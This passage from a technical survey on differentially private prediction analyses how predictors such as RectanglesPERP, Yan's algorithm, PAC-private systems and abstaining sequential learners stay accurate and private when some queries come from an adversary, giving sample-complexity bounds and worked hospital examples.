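A new phase can move the boundary inwards, because the new sets are larger and come from different queries. Stemmer limits this movement by dividing the outer part of the true rectangle into strips. For phase $p$, he marks off a strip along each side that holds a share $\alpha_p/d$ of all patients and lies further in than the strips of earlier phases. With $d=5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, each strip holds 1 per cent of patients in phase one and 0.5 per cent in phase two. If $D$ contains at least $2m_{p+1}$ positive points from each strip of the next phase, the outermost points on each side can't lie deeper than that strip. He defines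 the strips in the order in which RSC cuts its slices, so no two sides rely on the same points.

The attacker can add points to $D$ but can't remove the legitimate ones. Extra points deep inside the rectangle never count as outermost, and those near the edge only push the boundary outwards, towards its true position. Hostile queries harmed GenericBBL by taking up places in its fixed-size chunks. RectanglesPERP only needs each strip to receive enough legitimate queries, however many hostile ones arrive.

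All errors therefore lie in the strips. Stemmer states that their total weight is at most $\alpha$, but under his definition it is $2\alpha$, because each phase has $2d$ strips rather than $d$. Making the strips half as wide would correct this and change only the constants.

### Paying in queries instead of records

The share of legitimate queries, $\gamma$, directly affects only the length of a phase. Each strip for phase $p+1$ has to receive $2m_{p+1}$ legitimate queries during phase $p$, and for this Stemmer requires

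$$t_p \geq \frac{4d\,m_{p+1}}{\gamma\,\alpha_p}.$$

If only half as many queries are legitimate, the phase has to be twice as long. The general predictor can't just use a longer phase, because hostile queries may use up its budget before the phase ends. RectanglesPERP can, because every contested query that uses a set's budget also helps to replace that set.

Longer phases require somewhat larger boundary sets. The predictor draws more noise values, so the largest is larger. More queries also share the total $\delta^*$, so each gets a smaller $\delta_p$. Both effects are only logarithmic. For example, the largest of a hundred million Laplace values is typically about a third larger than the largest of a million.

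The number of labelled records follows from the size of the boundary sets. A set has to support about $2m$ medium answers, which requires noise of order $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon$, and this noise must stay well below $m$. So $m$ has to be of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithms. The records must also include about $2m$ points from each strip of the first phase, which holds a share of order $\alpha/d$ of the patients. This gives

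$$n = \Theta\!\left(\frac{d}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}\cdot\mathrm{polylog}\!\left(\frac{d}{\alpha\,\beta\,\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\delta^*}\right)\right),$$

where "polylog" stands for a power of the logarithm. In contrast, the general robust predictor needs a number that grows with $d^2/(\alpha^2\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ for rectangles.

Stemmer's informal version of the theorem gives the dependence on $\gamma$ as $\log^2(1/\gamma)$, but the parameters in his preprint contain the fifth power of a logarithm. Two of the five factors come from the length of the phase and the other three from $\delta_p$. The informal version therefore seems to apply when $\delta_p$ stays fixed as $\gamma$ changes, but in the algorithm $\delta_p$ shrinks with $\gamma$.

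Even the fifth power grows slowly. The following table fills in the conditions of the proof for five dimensions, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta^*$ of one in a million, and sets the few constants that Stemmer leaves unspecified to 1. All values are relative to those for $\gamma = 0.5$:

| $\gamma$ | Labelled examples, general predictor | Labelled examples, RectanglesPERP | Queries in its first phase | Legitimate queries among them |
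|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.6 | about 80 | 1.6 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 2.7 | about 13,000 | 2.7 |

Robustness therefore mostly lengthens the wait as measured in queries. The wait may grow much less in days. If patients keep coming at the usual rate and the attacker's queries are added to theirs, a phase with $\gamma = 0.01$ lasts only 1.6 times as long as one with $\gamma = 0.5$. The predictor stays accurate during the wait, and the hospital's main expense is the computing time to answer the hostile queries.

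RectanglesPERP is still far from practical. Under the same assumptions, it needs about 16 trillion labelled examples for $\gamma = 0.5$, though the general predictor needs far more even without robustness.

### The privacy proof

To prove that RectanglesPERP is private, Stemmer uses a technique from Cohen and colleagues that involves two imaginary programs. A simulator plays the part of the predictor in the privacy game, but has no information about whether the predictor received the challenged query. A helper has this information, but may use it only in differentially private computations. If the two together can reproduce exactly what the attacker would see, then the attacker's view is post-processing of the helper's private outputs.

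The simulator runs the tests as if the query had arrived. What it does next depends on the result:

- **No medium answer.** Low and high results leave no trace in the boundary sets, so the only difference is whether $D$ contains the query. The simulator carries on alone until the end of the phase. The helper then runs RSC on the correct version of $D$, and the simulator needs no more help.
- **A medium answer.** Two things differ: the count inside Stopper, and one replacement set. The helper starts a Stopper with the correct count. If the replacement set comes into use before the phase ends, the helper also starts ChallengeBT on the correct version of it.

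If the two cases differ in a training record instead of a query, the helper runs RSC once at the start. The simulator therefore needs the helper at most twice, however long the stream is. Each of these computations and the predictor as a whole are private with parameters of order $\varepsilon$ and $\delta_p$.

### Decision stumps

A decision stump compares one coordinate with a cut-off. For example, a hospital might record 1,000 measurements per patient, only one of which determines the diagnosis. The hospital doesn't know which measurement it is, what the cut-off is, or whether high or low values indicate the disease.

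Stumps are much simpler than rectangles in the same number of dimensions. *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Axis-Parallel Cuts* (2012) showed that the VC dimension is only of order $\log_2 d$ if the direction of the comparison is fixed. *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features* (2022) found the exact value for stumps that may point either way, which is the largest integer $v$ with

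$$\binom{v}{\lfloor v/2\rfloor} \leq 2d.$$

For 1,000 measurements this is 13. One could treat a stump as a rectangle with a single finite side, but RectanglesPERP would then need a number of examples proportional to $d$. Stemmer avoids this with DecisionPERP, which reduces the problem to one dimension:

1. Choose a measurement and a direction for which some cut-off makes few mistakes on the training records. The choice is random but strongly favours pairs with fewer mistakes, which keeps it private.
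2. Count the positive records and add Laplace noise to get a number $\hat p$.
3. Sort the records by the chosen measurement and relabel them, so that the $\hat p$ records at the positive end get the label 1 and the rest get 0.
4. Run RectanglesPERP on this one measurement, and ignore all the others in later queries.

RectanglesPERP needs training labels that fit a rule in its class perfectly, and the chosen measurement may not produce such labels. The relabelling in step 3 fixes this but makes a few labels wrong. Both the choice of measurement and the relabelling introduce errors on only about $\log(d/\beta)/\varepsilon$ records, which is negligible in a large enough training set.

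The relabelled rule depends on the sample, but learning guarantees usually assume a rule fixed before the sample is drawn. Stemmer notes that when the number of dimensions is constant, as it is here, his analysis also covers a rule chosen afterwards.

The total number of examples is

$$n = \Theta\!\left(\frac{\log d}{\alpha\,\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{polylog}\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha\,\beta\,\gamma\,\delta}\right)\right).$$

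The informal theorem simplifies this to $\frac{\log d}{\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log^2(1/\gamma)$, which overstates the bound when $d$ is large because it multiplies the factors in $d$ and $\gamma$, while the full formula keeps them in separate terms. For $d = 1{,}000$ measurements, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the first term of the full formula is about 70 before constants. Treating the stump as a rectangle would replace that term with $d/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, or 10,000.

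DecisionPERP chooses the measurement only once, from the hospital's own records. Hostile queries can therefore never make it switch to a different one.

### Where the method stops working

Both classes have boundaries that run along known axes, so the predictor can sort the data along directions fixed in advance. Slanted halfspaces have no fixed set of directions, and it is not obvious what should replace the boundary sets. No extension to other classes seems to have appeared. Yan's 2026 survey of earlier results still mentions Stemmer's work only as an improvement for a specific concept class.

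The method also depends heavily on correct training labels, because it keeps the most extreme positive examples, the ones mislabelling is most likely to produce. An attacker who could add about $m$ examples with very low readings, falsely labelled positive, would fill a left boundary set and could move that side of the rectangle almost anywhere. In the five-dimensional example, $m$ is only about 0.5 per cent of the training records.

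A phase without enough legitimate queries can permanently damage the predictor. Suppose an attacker sends only the reading 60.0 for a whole phase of the one-dimensional example. All these queries correctly get the label 1, and both new boundary sets consist of copies of 60.0. From then on, the predictor classifies every reading except 60.0 as abnormal. It learns only from queries that it labelled 1, so the interval never widens again. The coin flips in Stemmer's definition practically rule out such a phase, but a real attacker does not have to follow them.

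For rectangles, the privacy guarantee uses Stemmer's relaxed definition, which is a minor restriction if $\delta^*$ is small.

For data on an ordinary computer, a private learner that never updates is again a simpler alternative. Cohen and colleagues showed that such a learner can find a rectangle on a finite grid with about $d\log^*|X|$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 64-bit readings, this is about $5d$. RectanglesPERP is therefore mainly useful over the real line, where no such learner exists.

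## Can a private predictor cope if every query may be hostile?

Stemmer's robust predictors need a steady supply of legitimate queries. If every query may be hostile, only the labelled records carry reliable information about the target distribution. Answering each query with a separate private computation takes a training set that grows with the square root of the number of queries, $T$. Yan showed that a predictor can answer far more queries than this method allows, even if all of them may be hostile. But $T$ has to be finite, and Yan's predictor does not protect the privacy of the people who send the queries.

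### Four kinds of query stream

Yan distinguishes the streams by what the sender knows when choosing a query:

- An offline adversary hands over all $T$ queries before the predictor answers any of them.
- An oblivious adversary also fixes the whole list in advance, but the predictor sees only one query at a time.
- A stochastic stream consists of independent draws from the target distribution $D$.
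- An adaptive adversary chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

The table gives the number of labelled examples that suffices in each case, with the accuracy and privacy parameters fixed and constants omitted. All rows except the last come from Yan's survey of results.

| Queries | Labelled examples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any, paying for each answer | $\mathrm{VC}\cdot\sqrt{T}$ | Dwork and Feldman |
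| Offline | $\mathrm{VC}\cdot\log T$ | Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer |
| Stochastic | $\mathrm{VC}^{1.5}$ | Nandi and Bassily |
| Stochastic, with the queries protected too | $\mathrm{VC}^2$ | Naor and colleagues |
| Oblivious | $\mathrm{VC}^{3.5}\cdot\log^{3.5}T$ | Yan |
| Adaptive, for halfspaces in $d$ dimensions | $d^{5.5}\cdot\log T$ | Yan |
| A share $\gamma$ stochastic and the rest adaptive, with the queries protected too | $\mathrm{VC}^2/\gamma$ | Stemmer |

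The offline case has low overhead because, by Sauer's lemma, a concept class can label $T$ points in at most about $T^{\mathrm{VC}}$ ways. A predictor that has all the points in advance can privately pick one accurate labelling, with an overhead that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible labellings. An online predictor cannot do this, because it must label each point before the later ones arrive.

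Because of the high powers in Yan's bounds, the oblivious bound improves on the square-root bound only beyond about two billion queries for VC dimension 1, and about $10^{16}$ for VC dimension 10, even ignoring constant factors.

### Guessing the answer to a contested query

Yan's predictor starts like GenericBBL, with a separate model for each chunk of the training set and a noisy vote for each query. It differs in what happens after a contested query:

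1. Each chunk's model is the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on that chunk, among all the rules still allowed. At first, every rule in the concept class is allowed.
2. BetweenThresholds compares the share of votes for 1 with 3/8 and 5/8. If the result is clear, the predictor gives the majority's answer.
3. If the query is contested, the predictor answers with a coin toss. It then discards every rule that would have answered differently, and each chunk chooses a new model from the rules that remain.

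All the models now agree about that query, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it, which was enough to exhaust GenericBBL.

The number of contested queries stays small if the adversary is oblivious. The proof starts with a list of all the labellings of the $T$ queries that the allowed rules can produce. At a contested query, one of the two labels appears in at most half of the remaining labellings, and the coin picks that label half the time. So each contested query has at least an even chance of halving the list. Once a single labelling remains, the rules that remain agree on every later query. This takes about $\mathrm{VC}\cdot\log T$ contested queries, plus a term for the allowed failure probability. For the hospital's thresholds, a million readings have at most 1,000,001 labellings, so 20 halvings are enough, and the expected number of contested queries is at most about 40. The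 predictor doesn't need to compute the list, which is used only in the proof.

### Why wrong guesses do little harm

Half of the coin tosses may well be wrong, and every later model has to agree with them. Suppose the true cut-off is 50, the models' cut-offs range from 49.8 to 50.2, and an attacker asks about 50.1. If the coin gives 0, all later cut-offs must lie above 50.1, and patients between 50 and 50.1 get the wrong answer for as long as the predictor runs.

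There are few such patients, because a query is contested only if at least a quarter of the models vote for each label. Whichever label the coin picks, some chunk already has a model that gives this label, agrees with all the earlier guesses and makes few mistakes on its own chunk. The chunks are large enough that the error rate of any rule in the class differs by at most $2\tau$ between chunks, for a small tolerance $\tau$, so every other chunk could use that model with an error rate at most $2\tau$ higher. After $v$ contested queries, the models' error has grown by at most about $2v\tau$. The vote can multiply the error by up to four, since a wrong answer requires at least a quarter of the models to be wrong.

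To keep the final error at $\alpha$, $\tau$ must be of order $\alpha/v$. This requirement explains the powers in the bound:

- With $v$ of order $\mathrm{VC}\cdot\log T$, each chunk needs about $\mathrm{VC}/\tau^2$ examples, which grows with $\mathrm{VC}^3\log^2 T$.
- The number of chunks grows with $\sqrt{v}\cdot\log T$, or $\mathrm{VC}^{0.5}\log^{1.5}T$. The square root comes from composition over the contested answers, and the other factor from the largest of $T$ noise values.

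Their product is $\mathrm{VC}^{3.5}\log^{3.5}T$. In the example with 40 contested queries, a final error of 10 per cent requires a $\tau$ of about 0.0003, so each chunk needs about ten million records, ignoring constant factors.

The halving argument requires the list of queries to be fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker can wait for each guess before choosing the next reading, and on the real line there is always another reading between the cut-offs still allowed. The bisection search that found GenericBBL's contested readings is adaptive, so the oblivious guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee does cover a script that works through a prepared list, and it covers doctors who send only borderline patients, as long as earlier answers do not influence which patients they send.

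### Halfspaces against an adaptive attacker

For halfspaces, Yan found a way to limit the contested queries whatever the attacker does. A halfspace assigns the label 1 when a weighted sum of $d$ readings reaches a limit,

$$a_1x_1+\dots+a_dx_d \geq w.$$

Each rule is therefore a point with $d+1$ coordinates, the weights and the limit. A query $x$ divides this space of rules along the flat surface where the weighted sum equals $w$. The rules on one side label the query 1, and those on the other label it 0. After a contested query, the predictor keeps only the rules that lie on the surface. This removes one dimension, so there can be at most $d+1$ contested queries.

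The hospital's thresholds are halfspaces in one dimension. When the direction of the rule is known, the hospital needs only one contested query, because it can adopt that reading as its cut-off. Some models had cut-offs below the reading and others above it, and any value between two nearly correct cut-offs is also nearly correct.

In more dimensions, the predictor can again find an acceptable rule between two good ones, at the point where the line joining them crosses the surface. But this rule may get an example wrong whenever either of the two does, so the error could double with each contested query. Yan avoids the doubling by scoring rules with a measure that Haim Kaplan, Yishay Mansour, Uri Stemmer and Eliad Tsfadia introduced in 2020. On this measure, a rule between two others never scores below the worse of them. Converting the score back into an error rate introduces a factor of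 $d+1$, and the final error is of order $d^2\tau$. Each of the roughly $\sqrt{d}\cdot\log T$ chunks then needs about $d^5$ examples.

The published description needs one small correction. A rule whose weights and limit are all zero lies on every surface, so it counts as satisfying every example, even though it labels everything 1. Requiring the examples to clear the boundary by a fixed margin would exclude this rule, and the rest of the argument seems to hold with that change.

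### What Yan's predictor gives up

The operator has to choose $T$ before collecting the records, because the number of chunks depends on $T$. Squaring $T$ doubles the training set for halfspaces and multiplies it by about 11 in the oblivious case.

For thresholds on the real line, no improvement can remove this limit altogether, because no finite training set is enough for an endless stream of hostile queries. If a predictor stays accurate whatever the queries are, the reduction of Naor and colleagues turns it into a private learner for any finite domain that $T$ random queries can cover. The predictor therefore needs on the order of $\log^* T$ examples, a number that grows extremely slowly but without bound.

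The predictor also fails to keep its queries private. In the one-dimensional example, the first contested reading becomes the hospital's cut-off. If that reading came from a patient, anyone can later find its exact value by bisection. Yan leaves open whether a predictor could also protect the queries while its training set still grows only with a power of $\log T$. It is also unknown whether concept classes other than halfspaces can withstand an adaptive adversary with a training set that grows this slowly, and whether the oblivious bound could grow only linearly with the VC dimension.

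### Updating only on trusted samples

Naor and colleagues suggested that a predictor could update itself on fresh unlabelled samples instead of its queries. For instance, the hospital could use readings from its own laboratory without waiting for diagnoses. An attacker who only sends queries then can't dilute or replace a training set.

Hostile queries can still use up privacy budget, so the safest design budgets for every query as if it were contested, as the conference version of their paper does. Stemmer's rough count for robust predictors then applies, with $\gamma$ replaced by $s$, the number of trusted samples per query. In the earlier example with VC dimension 10, one trusted sample for every two queries would require 20,000 labelled records.

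The hospital can count its trusted samples, but it can only guess what share of queries is legitimate. An attacker can still interrupt the predictor by flooding it with queries. Multiplying the traffic by 100 divides $s$ by 100, and the round's answers run out before enough new samples have arrived. The predictor then has to stop until they arrive, but it resumes without losing accuracy.

This design also needs almost nothing extra to protect the queries, because a query affects later answers only by bringing the end of the round closer. The people whose data make up the trusted samples still need protection, and their readings must follow the same distribution as those of the people who send queries. If the laboratory mostly tested patients who were already ill, its readings would be a poor guide for a screening service.

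### Never updating, with a different privacy guarantee

A predictor that never updates cannot learn anything false from a query. Under differential privacy, such a predictor needs as many examples as a private learner, but this lower bound does not apply to other definitions of privacy. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) uses a definition that limits how much an attacker can learn about a randomly chosen training set.

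The system draws 128 overlapping subsets from a pool of records, so that each record is in exactly 64 of them, and trains a model on each subset. It picks one of these models at random, keeps the choice secret, and uses that model to answer every query. For each query, the system measures how much the 128 models disagree and adds enough noise to the secret model's answer to hide which model gave it. If all the models agree, the answer reveals nothing about the choice and needs no noise.

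An attacker could combine many answers, so the system also keeps track of what a perfectly informed attacker would by now believe about the secret subset, and adjusts the noise to that belief. Zhu and colleagues prove that the total leakage, measured as mutual information between the secret and the answers, is then at most $bT$, where $b$ is the allowance per query. This holds for adaptive queries too. If $p$ is the attacker's chance of correctly telling whether a given record is in the secret subset, where guessing would give one half, then

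$$p\ln(2p)+(1-p)\ln(2(1-p)) \leq bT.$$

With $b=2^{-32}$ and a million queries, $p$ is at most 51.08 per cent. The table shows the accuracy at this setting, in per cent:

| Task | Trained on the whole pool, no noise | Trained on half the pool, no noise | With $b=2^{-32}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 87.39 | 87.17 | 85.84 |
| Images in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 97.37 | 95.80 | 87.79 |
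| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 84.02 | 77.79 | 56.11 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 87.10 | 85.13 | 69.10 |

Reducing $b$ from $2^{-16}$ to $2^{-32}$ hardly changed these results. At $2^{-32}$, if even one of the 128 models disagrees with the rest, the noise is so large that the answer is a nearly random choice between the two labels in dispute. At $2^{-16}$, the noise is already large wherever the models are seriously divided. Unanimous answers have no noise at any setting. The method therefore suits tasks on which models trained on different halves of the data nearly always agree.

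Contested queries cannot exhaust this system any faster than ordinary ones, since each query uses up at most $b$. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the system can still answer only about 477 million queries before its bound on $p$ matches that of differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$. A script sending ten queries a second would reach that number in about 18 months.

The two guarantees differ even when they give the same bound on $p$. Differential privacy holds for every possible training set and hides whether any one record was in it, even from an attacker who knows all the others. PAC privacy averages over a random choice of training set and hides only which half of the pool supplied the answers. Because PAC privacy assumes the attacker already knows the pool, it does not protect a patient who wants to hide that the hospital has her record.

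In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) applied the method to GPT-2, a small language model, and made some of the models memorise a test phrase. At one setting, an attacker could not tell whether the phrase was in the secret subset, but the system still produced it, at about the same rate whether or not it was there. The method kept at least 74 per cent of the benefit of training on the private text, with the same 51.08 per cent bound after a million tokens. But every token (a word or part of a word) counts as a query, so a million tokens are only 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each.

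To get past the limit on queries, Zhu and colleagues used the system to label 210,000 public images and trained a new model on the labels that the noise was unlikely to have changed. This model classified 91.86 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its owner can publish it or let it answer any number of queries. The researchers say that collected user queries could replace the public images, but an attacker could then poison the model again by filling the collection with uninformative inputs, as in the dilution of GenericBBL.

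### Learning from the true labels

Some services find out soon after each answer whether it was right. An advertising system sees whether the user clicked, and a navigation system sees how long the journey took. In this setting, called online learning, there is no target distribution. The adversary may choose every example, as long as some rule in the concept class fits all the labels. The aim is to make few mistakes in total, which also limits the mistakes on legitimate users' queries.

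Without privacy, the best possible guarantee is $d$ mistakes, where $d$ is now the Littlestone dimension. Kaplan and colleagues made any such learner private by running $k$ copies of it. The copies vote on each query. When the true label arrives, the predictor gives it to one copy chosen at random and restores the others to their state before the query, so each user has a lasting effect on only one copy. If the vote is wrong, a constant fraction of the copies must have been wrong, so the chosen copy has a fair chance of learning from a mistake. Each copy can make at most $d$ mistakes, which limits the predictor to roughly $kd$ mistakes. The true labels of an attacker's difficult queries also help to train the copies.

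Kaplan and colleagues release only the answers, and they protect each user's query from all the others. Publishing the complete rule in every round is harder. For this version, *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) reduced the dependence on $d$ from doubly exponential to polynomial, but only against an oblivious adversary. *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) handled adaptive adversaries with a number of mistakes that grows with $\log T$, improving on the best earlier bound, which grew with $\sqrt{T}$. Sanyal's bound for predictors that release only answers does not grow with $T$, but it also holds only against oblivious adversaries.

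| Result | What it releases | Adversary | Mistakes, up to smaller factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Answers | Adaptive | $d^2\log^2(1/\delta)\log^2 T/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Sanyal | Answers | Oblivious | $2^{2^{O(d^2)}}\log^2(1/(\varepsilon\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Lyu | Complete rules | Oblivious | $d^{9.5}\log T\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ |
| Li and colleagues | Complete rules | Adaptive | $2^{2^{O(d)}}(\log T+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ |

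None of this helps with thresholds on the real line, which have infinite Littlestone dimension. An adversary can therefore make any learner of these thresholds wrong about half the time, with or without privacy. With 64-bit readings, the dimension falls to 64. But for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the bound of Kaplan and colleagues still exceeds the number of queries until there have been about 300 million, ignoring constant factors.

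The hospital would also need a correct diagnosis after every query, but a reading that an attacker made up has no patient to diagnose. If the attacker supplies the labels too, they may fit no rule in the class. Li and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for this case, comparing the learner with the best single rule in hindsight. The learner makes at most about $d\sqrt{T}/\varepsilon$ more mistakes than that rule, plus a term that grows more slowly with $T$. If an attacker submits $F$ false labels, the true rule disagrees with all of them, so the best rule makes at most $F$ mistakes. The learner may then make up to $F$ mistakes beyond that margin, and all of them could be on real patients.

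## What can be guaranteed if the predictor may decline to answer?

A predictor of thresholds on the real line can cope with any number of hostile queries if it receives correct labels and may abstain. Correct labels alone are not enough. With both, it makes few errors but declines to answer some legitimate queries. Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. Kalai and Kanade (2021) make this point about medical diagnosis in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). A doctor who gets no answer can order another test.

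### The abstention model

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied queries that arrive one at a time. An adversary first picks the target distribution $D$ and the true rule. Each of the $T$ rounds then has three steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject a query of its own choice. If it does not, the query is a fresh draw from $D$.
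2. The predictor answers 0 or 1, or abstains. Nobody tells it whether the query was injected.
3. The predictor sees the correct label.

The misclassification error is the number of wrong answers, and the abstention error is the number of legitimate queries on which the predictor abstained. Write $y_t$ for the correct label, $\hat y_t$ for the predictor's output and $\bot$ for an abstention. The total error is then

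$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\hat y_t\neq\bot,\ \hat y_t\neq y_t]\;+\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\hat y_t=\bot,\ \text{query } t \text{ is legitimate}].$$

A wrong answer to any query counts as an error, and so does an abstention unless the query was injected. A predictor that always abstains is never wrong, but its abstention error equals the number of legitimate queries.

### The Littlestone dimension

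If all queries come from $D$, a predictor of thresholds can use any cut-off that fits the labels so far and make only about $\log T$ mistakes. An adversary who can inject queries defeats this method by repeatedly asking about a reading between the predictor's current cut-off and the true one. Each time, the predictor answers wrongly and then adjusts its cut-off.

One could instead treat every query as hostile. The number of mistakes then depends on the Littlestone dimension rather than the VC dimension. A questioner's plan can be drawn as a binary tree in which each node holds an input and has one branch for each possible correct label, 0 or 1. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. A questioner who follows this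 tree and declares every answer wrong forces that many mistakes, and an algorithm by Nick Littlestone never makes more.

For thresholds, the tree is a bisection search. With seven possible readings, the questioner starts with the fourth, moves to the second or sixth, and finishes with one of the odd-numbered ones. Each of the eight label sequences fits some cut-off, so the dimension is 3. With $N$ readings it is about $\log_2 N$, so it is infinite on the real line. The VC dimension stays at 1 because it requires a fixed set of points, while the inputs in a tree may depend on earlier labels.

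### Answering only when certain

For thresholds, abstention prevents all errors. The predictor stores the highest reading known to be healthy and the lowest known to be ill. It abstains on readings between these two and answers all others.

The predictor also abstains on few patients. Among the first $n$ legitimate readings, the last to arrive can fall into the gap only if it is the highest healthy reading or the lowest ill one. All orders of arrival are equally likely, so the probability of this is at most $2/n$. Summed over a million legitimate queries, this gives at most about 29 abstentions on average. Injected readings have correct labels and can only narrow the gap, so the adversary cannot raise this number.

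The same caution fails for slightly richer classes. For example, a disease may be present only when a reading lies within some unknown range, which may be very narrow. While all known patients are healthy, any new reading could fall within that range, so a predictor that answers only when certain abstains on every one. Goel and colleagues instead accept a small risk of error. If the nearest known readings on both sides have the same label, their predictor gives that label. With a single range, it can be wrong only once, because the mistake reveals where the range is.

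### When the predictor knows the distribution

Goel and colleagues extended this idea to every class of finite VC dimension $d$, for a predictor that knows $D$ but not the true rule. The predictor keeps the set of rules that fit all labels so far. It measures their remaining uncertainty by $\rho_k$, the probability that they can label $k$ fresh draws from $D$ in every possible way. It begins with $k=d$ and treats each query $x$ as follows:

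1. Compute what $\rho_k$ would become if the label of $x$ were 0, and what it would become if the label were 1.
2. If both values are at least 60 per cent of the current $\rho_k$, abstain. Otherwise, answer with the label that has the larger value.
3. After seeing the correct label, discard the rules that disagree with it. If $\rho_k$ has fallen to $T^{-k}$ or less, reduce $k$ by 1.

Once $\rho_1$ is at most $1/T$, the predictor answers only when all the remaining rules agree.

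Every mistake cuts $\rho_k$ to less than 60 per cent of its value. At level $k$ this can happen only about $2k\ln T$ times, so the total number of mistakes over all levels is of order $d^2\log T$.

Abstentions on legitimate queries are rare for a different reason. If the remaining rules can label $k$ points in every way whether $x$ has label 0 or 1, they can label $x$ and the $k$ points together in every way. So if $\rho_k$ stays large for both labels of many queries, $\rho_{k+1}$ must be large too. But the predictor has already reduced $\rho_{k+1}$ to at most $T^{-(k+1)}$. Goel and colleagues show that it abstains on a legitimate query with probability at most $5\rho_{k+1}/\rho_k \le 5/T$. Over all rounds and levels, it abstains on at most $6d$ legitimate queries on average.

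Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved both bounds by combining the levels into one quantity,

$$\Theta=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k ,$$

where $\beta$ is a weight that the operator chooses. This quantity starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$, never falls below 1, and loses at least a quarter of its value with each mistake. The predictor therefore makes at most $d\ln(1+\beta)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes, and it abstains on at most $2T/\beta$ legitimate queries on average. For VC dimension 10, a million queries and $\beta=T$, that means at most 480 wrong answers and two abstentions. The older method's bounds are about 1,500 and 60.

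These guarantees hold however many queries the adversary injects, even if it adapts to earlier answers. But they assume extensive knowledge of $D$. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, point out that estimating the necessary probabilities in the obvious way would take $T^{O(d)}$ samples.

### Learning from a mixed stream

A predictor that does not know $D$ has only the stream to work from, and it cannot tell legitimate queries from injected ones. Goel and colleagues solved this case for classes of VC dimension 1.

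Thresholds are one such class, but others are harder. Suppose a file is lost on a large disk, each query names a folder, and the label is 1 if the folder contains the file, directly or in a subfolder. Two folders are either nested or separate, so no two can take all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is 1. Each label of 0 may rule out only one folder among thousands, so a predictor that answers only when the label is certain could abstain almost forever. Shai Ben-David proved that every class of VC dimension 1 has this tree structure once one relabels the inputs relative to a fixed reference rule.

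When a folder's label is uncertain, Goel and colleagues' algorithm counts the earlier queries whose labels would follow if this folder contained the file. These are mainly folders elsewhere on the disk, which then could not contain it. The algorithm answers 0 if there are at least $\alpha$ such queries (here $\alpha$ is a count, not an error rate) and abstains otherwise. If this answer is wrong, the folder does contain the file, so at least $\alpha$ earlier labels now follow from it. This limits the number of wrong answers to $2T/\alpha$.

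Goel and colleagues prove that among any $n$ legitimate queries, there are at most $\alpha$ on which an adversary could make the predictor abstain, whatever it injects. The latest query is equally likely to be any of the $n$, so the predictor abstains on it with probability at most $\alpha/n$. Summing these probabilities bounds the expected number of abstentions by about $\alpha\ln T$. With $\alpha=\sqrt{T/\ln T}$, the bounds on wrong answers and abstentions are both of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. For a million queries, they are about 7,400 wrong answers and 3,700 abstentions.

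They found a similar algorithm for axis-parallel boxes in $p$ dimensions, with errors of order $p\sqrt{T\log T}$. The algorithm keeps track of the smallest box containing the known positive examples. If a query falls outside this box and its label is uncertain, the algorithm answers 0 when at least $\alpha$ earlier queries lie between the query and the box on some axis. Otherwise, it abstains.

Edelman and Goel proved that the square root is unavoidable. In their construction, for a million queries, the file lies 1,000 folders deep, and each folder on the way has 1,000 subfolders. The stream has 1,000 blocks of 1,000 queries, and the queries in each block are about random subfolders of the next folder on the path. One block, chosen at random, is legitimate, and the adversary injects all the others. The predictor sees the same stream whichever block is legitimate, so it could identify that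 block only if it knew $D$. If it abstains, the chance that the query was legitimate is 1 in 1,000. If it answers 0 before the right subfolder has come up in the block, the chance of a mistake is about the same. Either choice adds about $1/\sqrt T$ per query to the expected number of mistakes and abstentions on legitimate queries, so the total is of order $\sqrt T$.

### Richer classes

Three 2026 papers dealt with richer classes and an unknown distribution. Edelman and Goel's bounds depend on the inference dimension. Halfspaces compute a score and answer 1 if it is at least zero. For a class of such rules, the inference dimension is the smallest $k$ such that in any set of $k$ points, at least one point's label follows from the labels of the others and the order of their scores. The total error is then of order $T^{1-1/k}$, up to logarithms. For halfspaces in the plane, $k$ is 5, which gives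 $T^{4/5}$. A looser notion, which they call certificate dimension, improves this to $T^{2/3}$.

Earlier work by Avrim Blum and colleagues showed that halfspaces in the plane are not robustly learnable if an attacker can add correctly labelled points to the training set to force an error on a chosen test point. Abstention helps because the attacker may need many hostile queries to spoil one legitimate answer. If the predictor abstains on the hostile queries or labels them correctly, it makes only one error during the whole attack.

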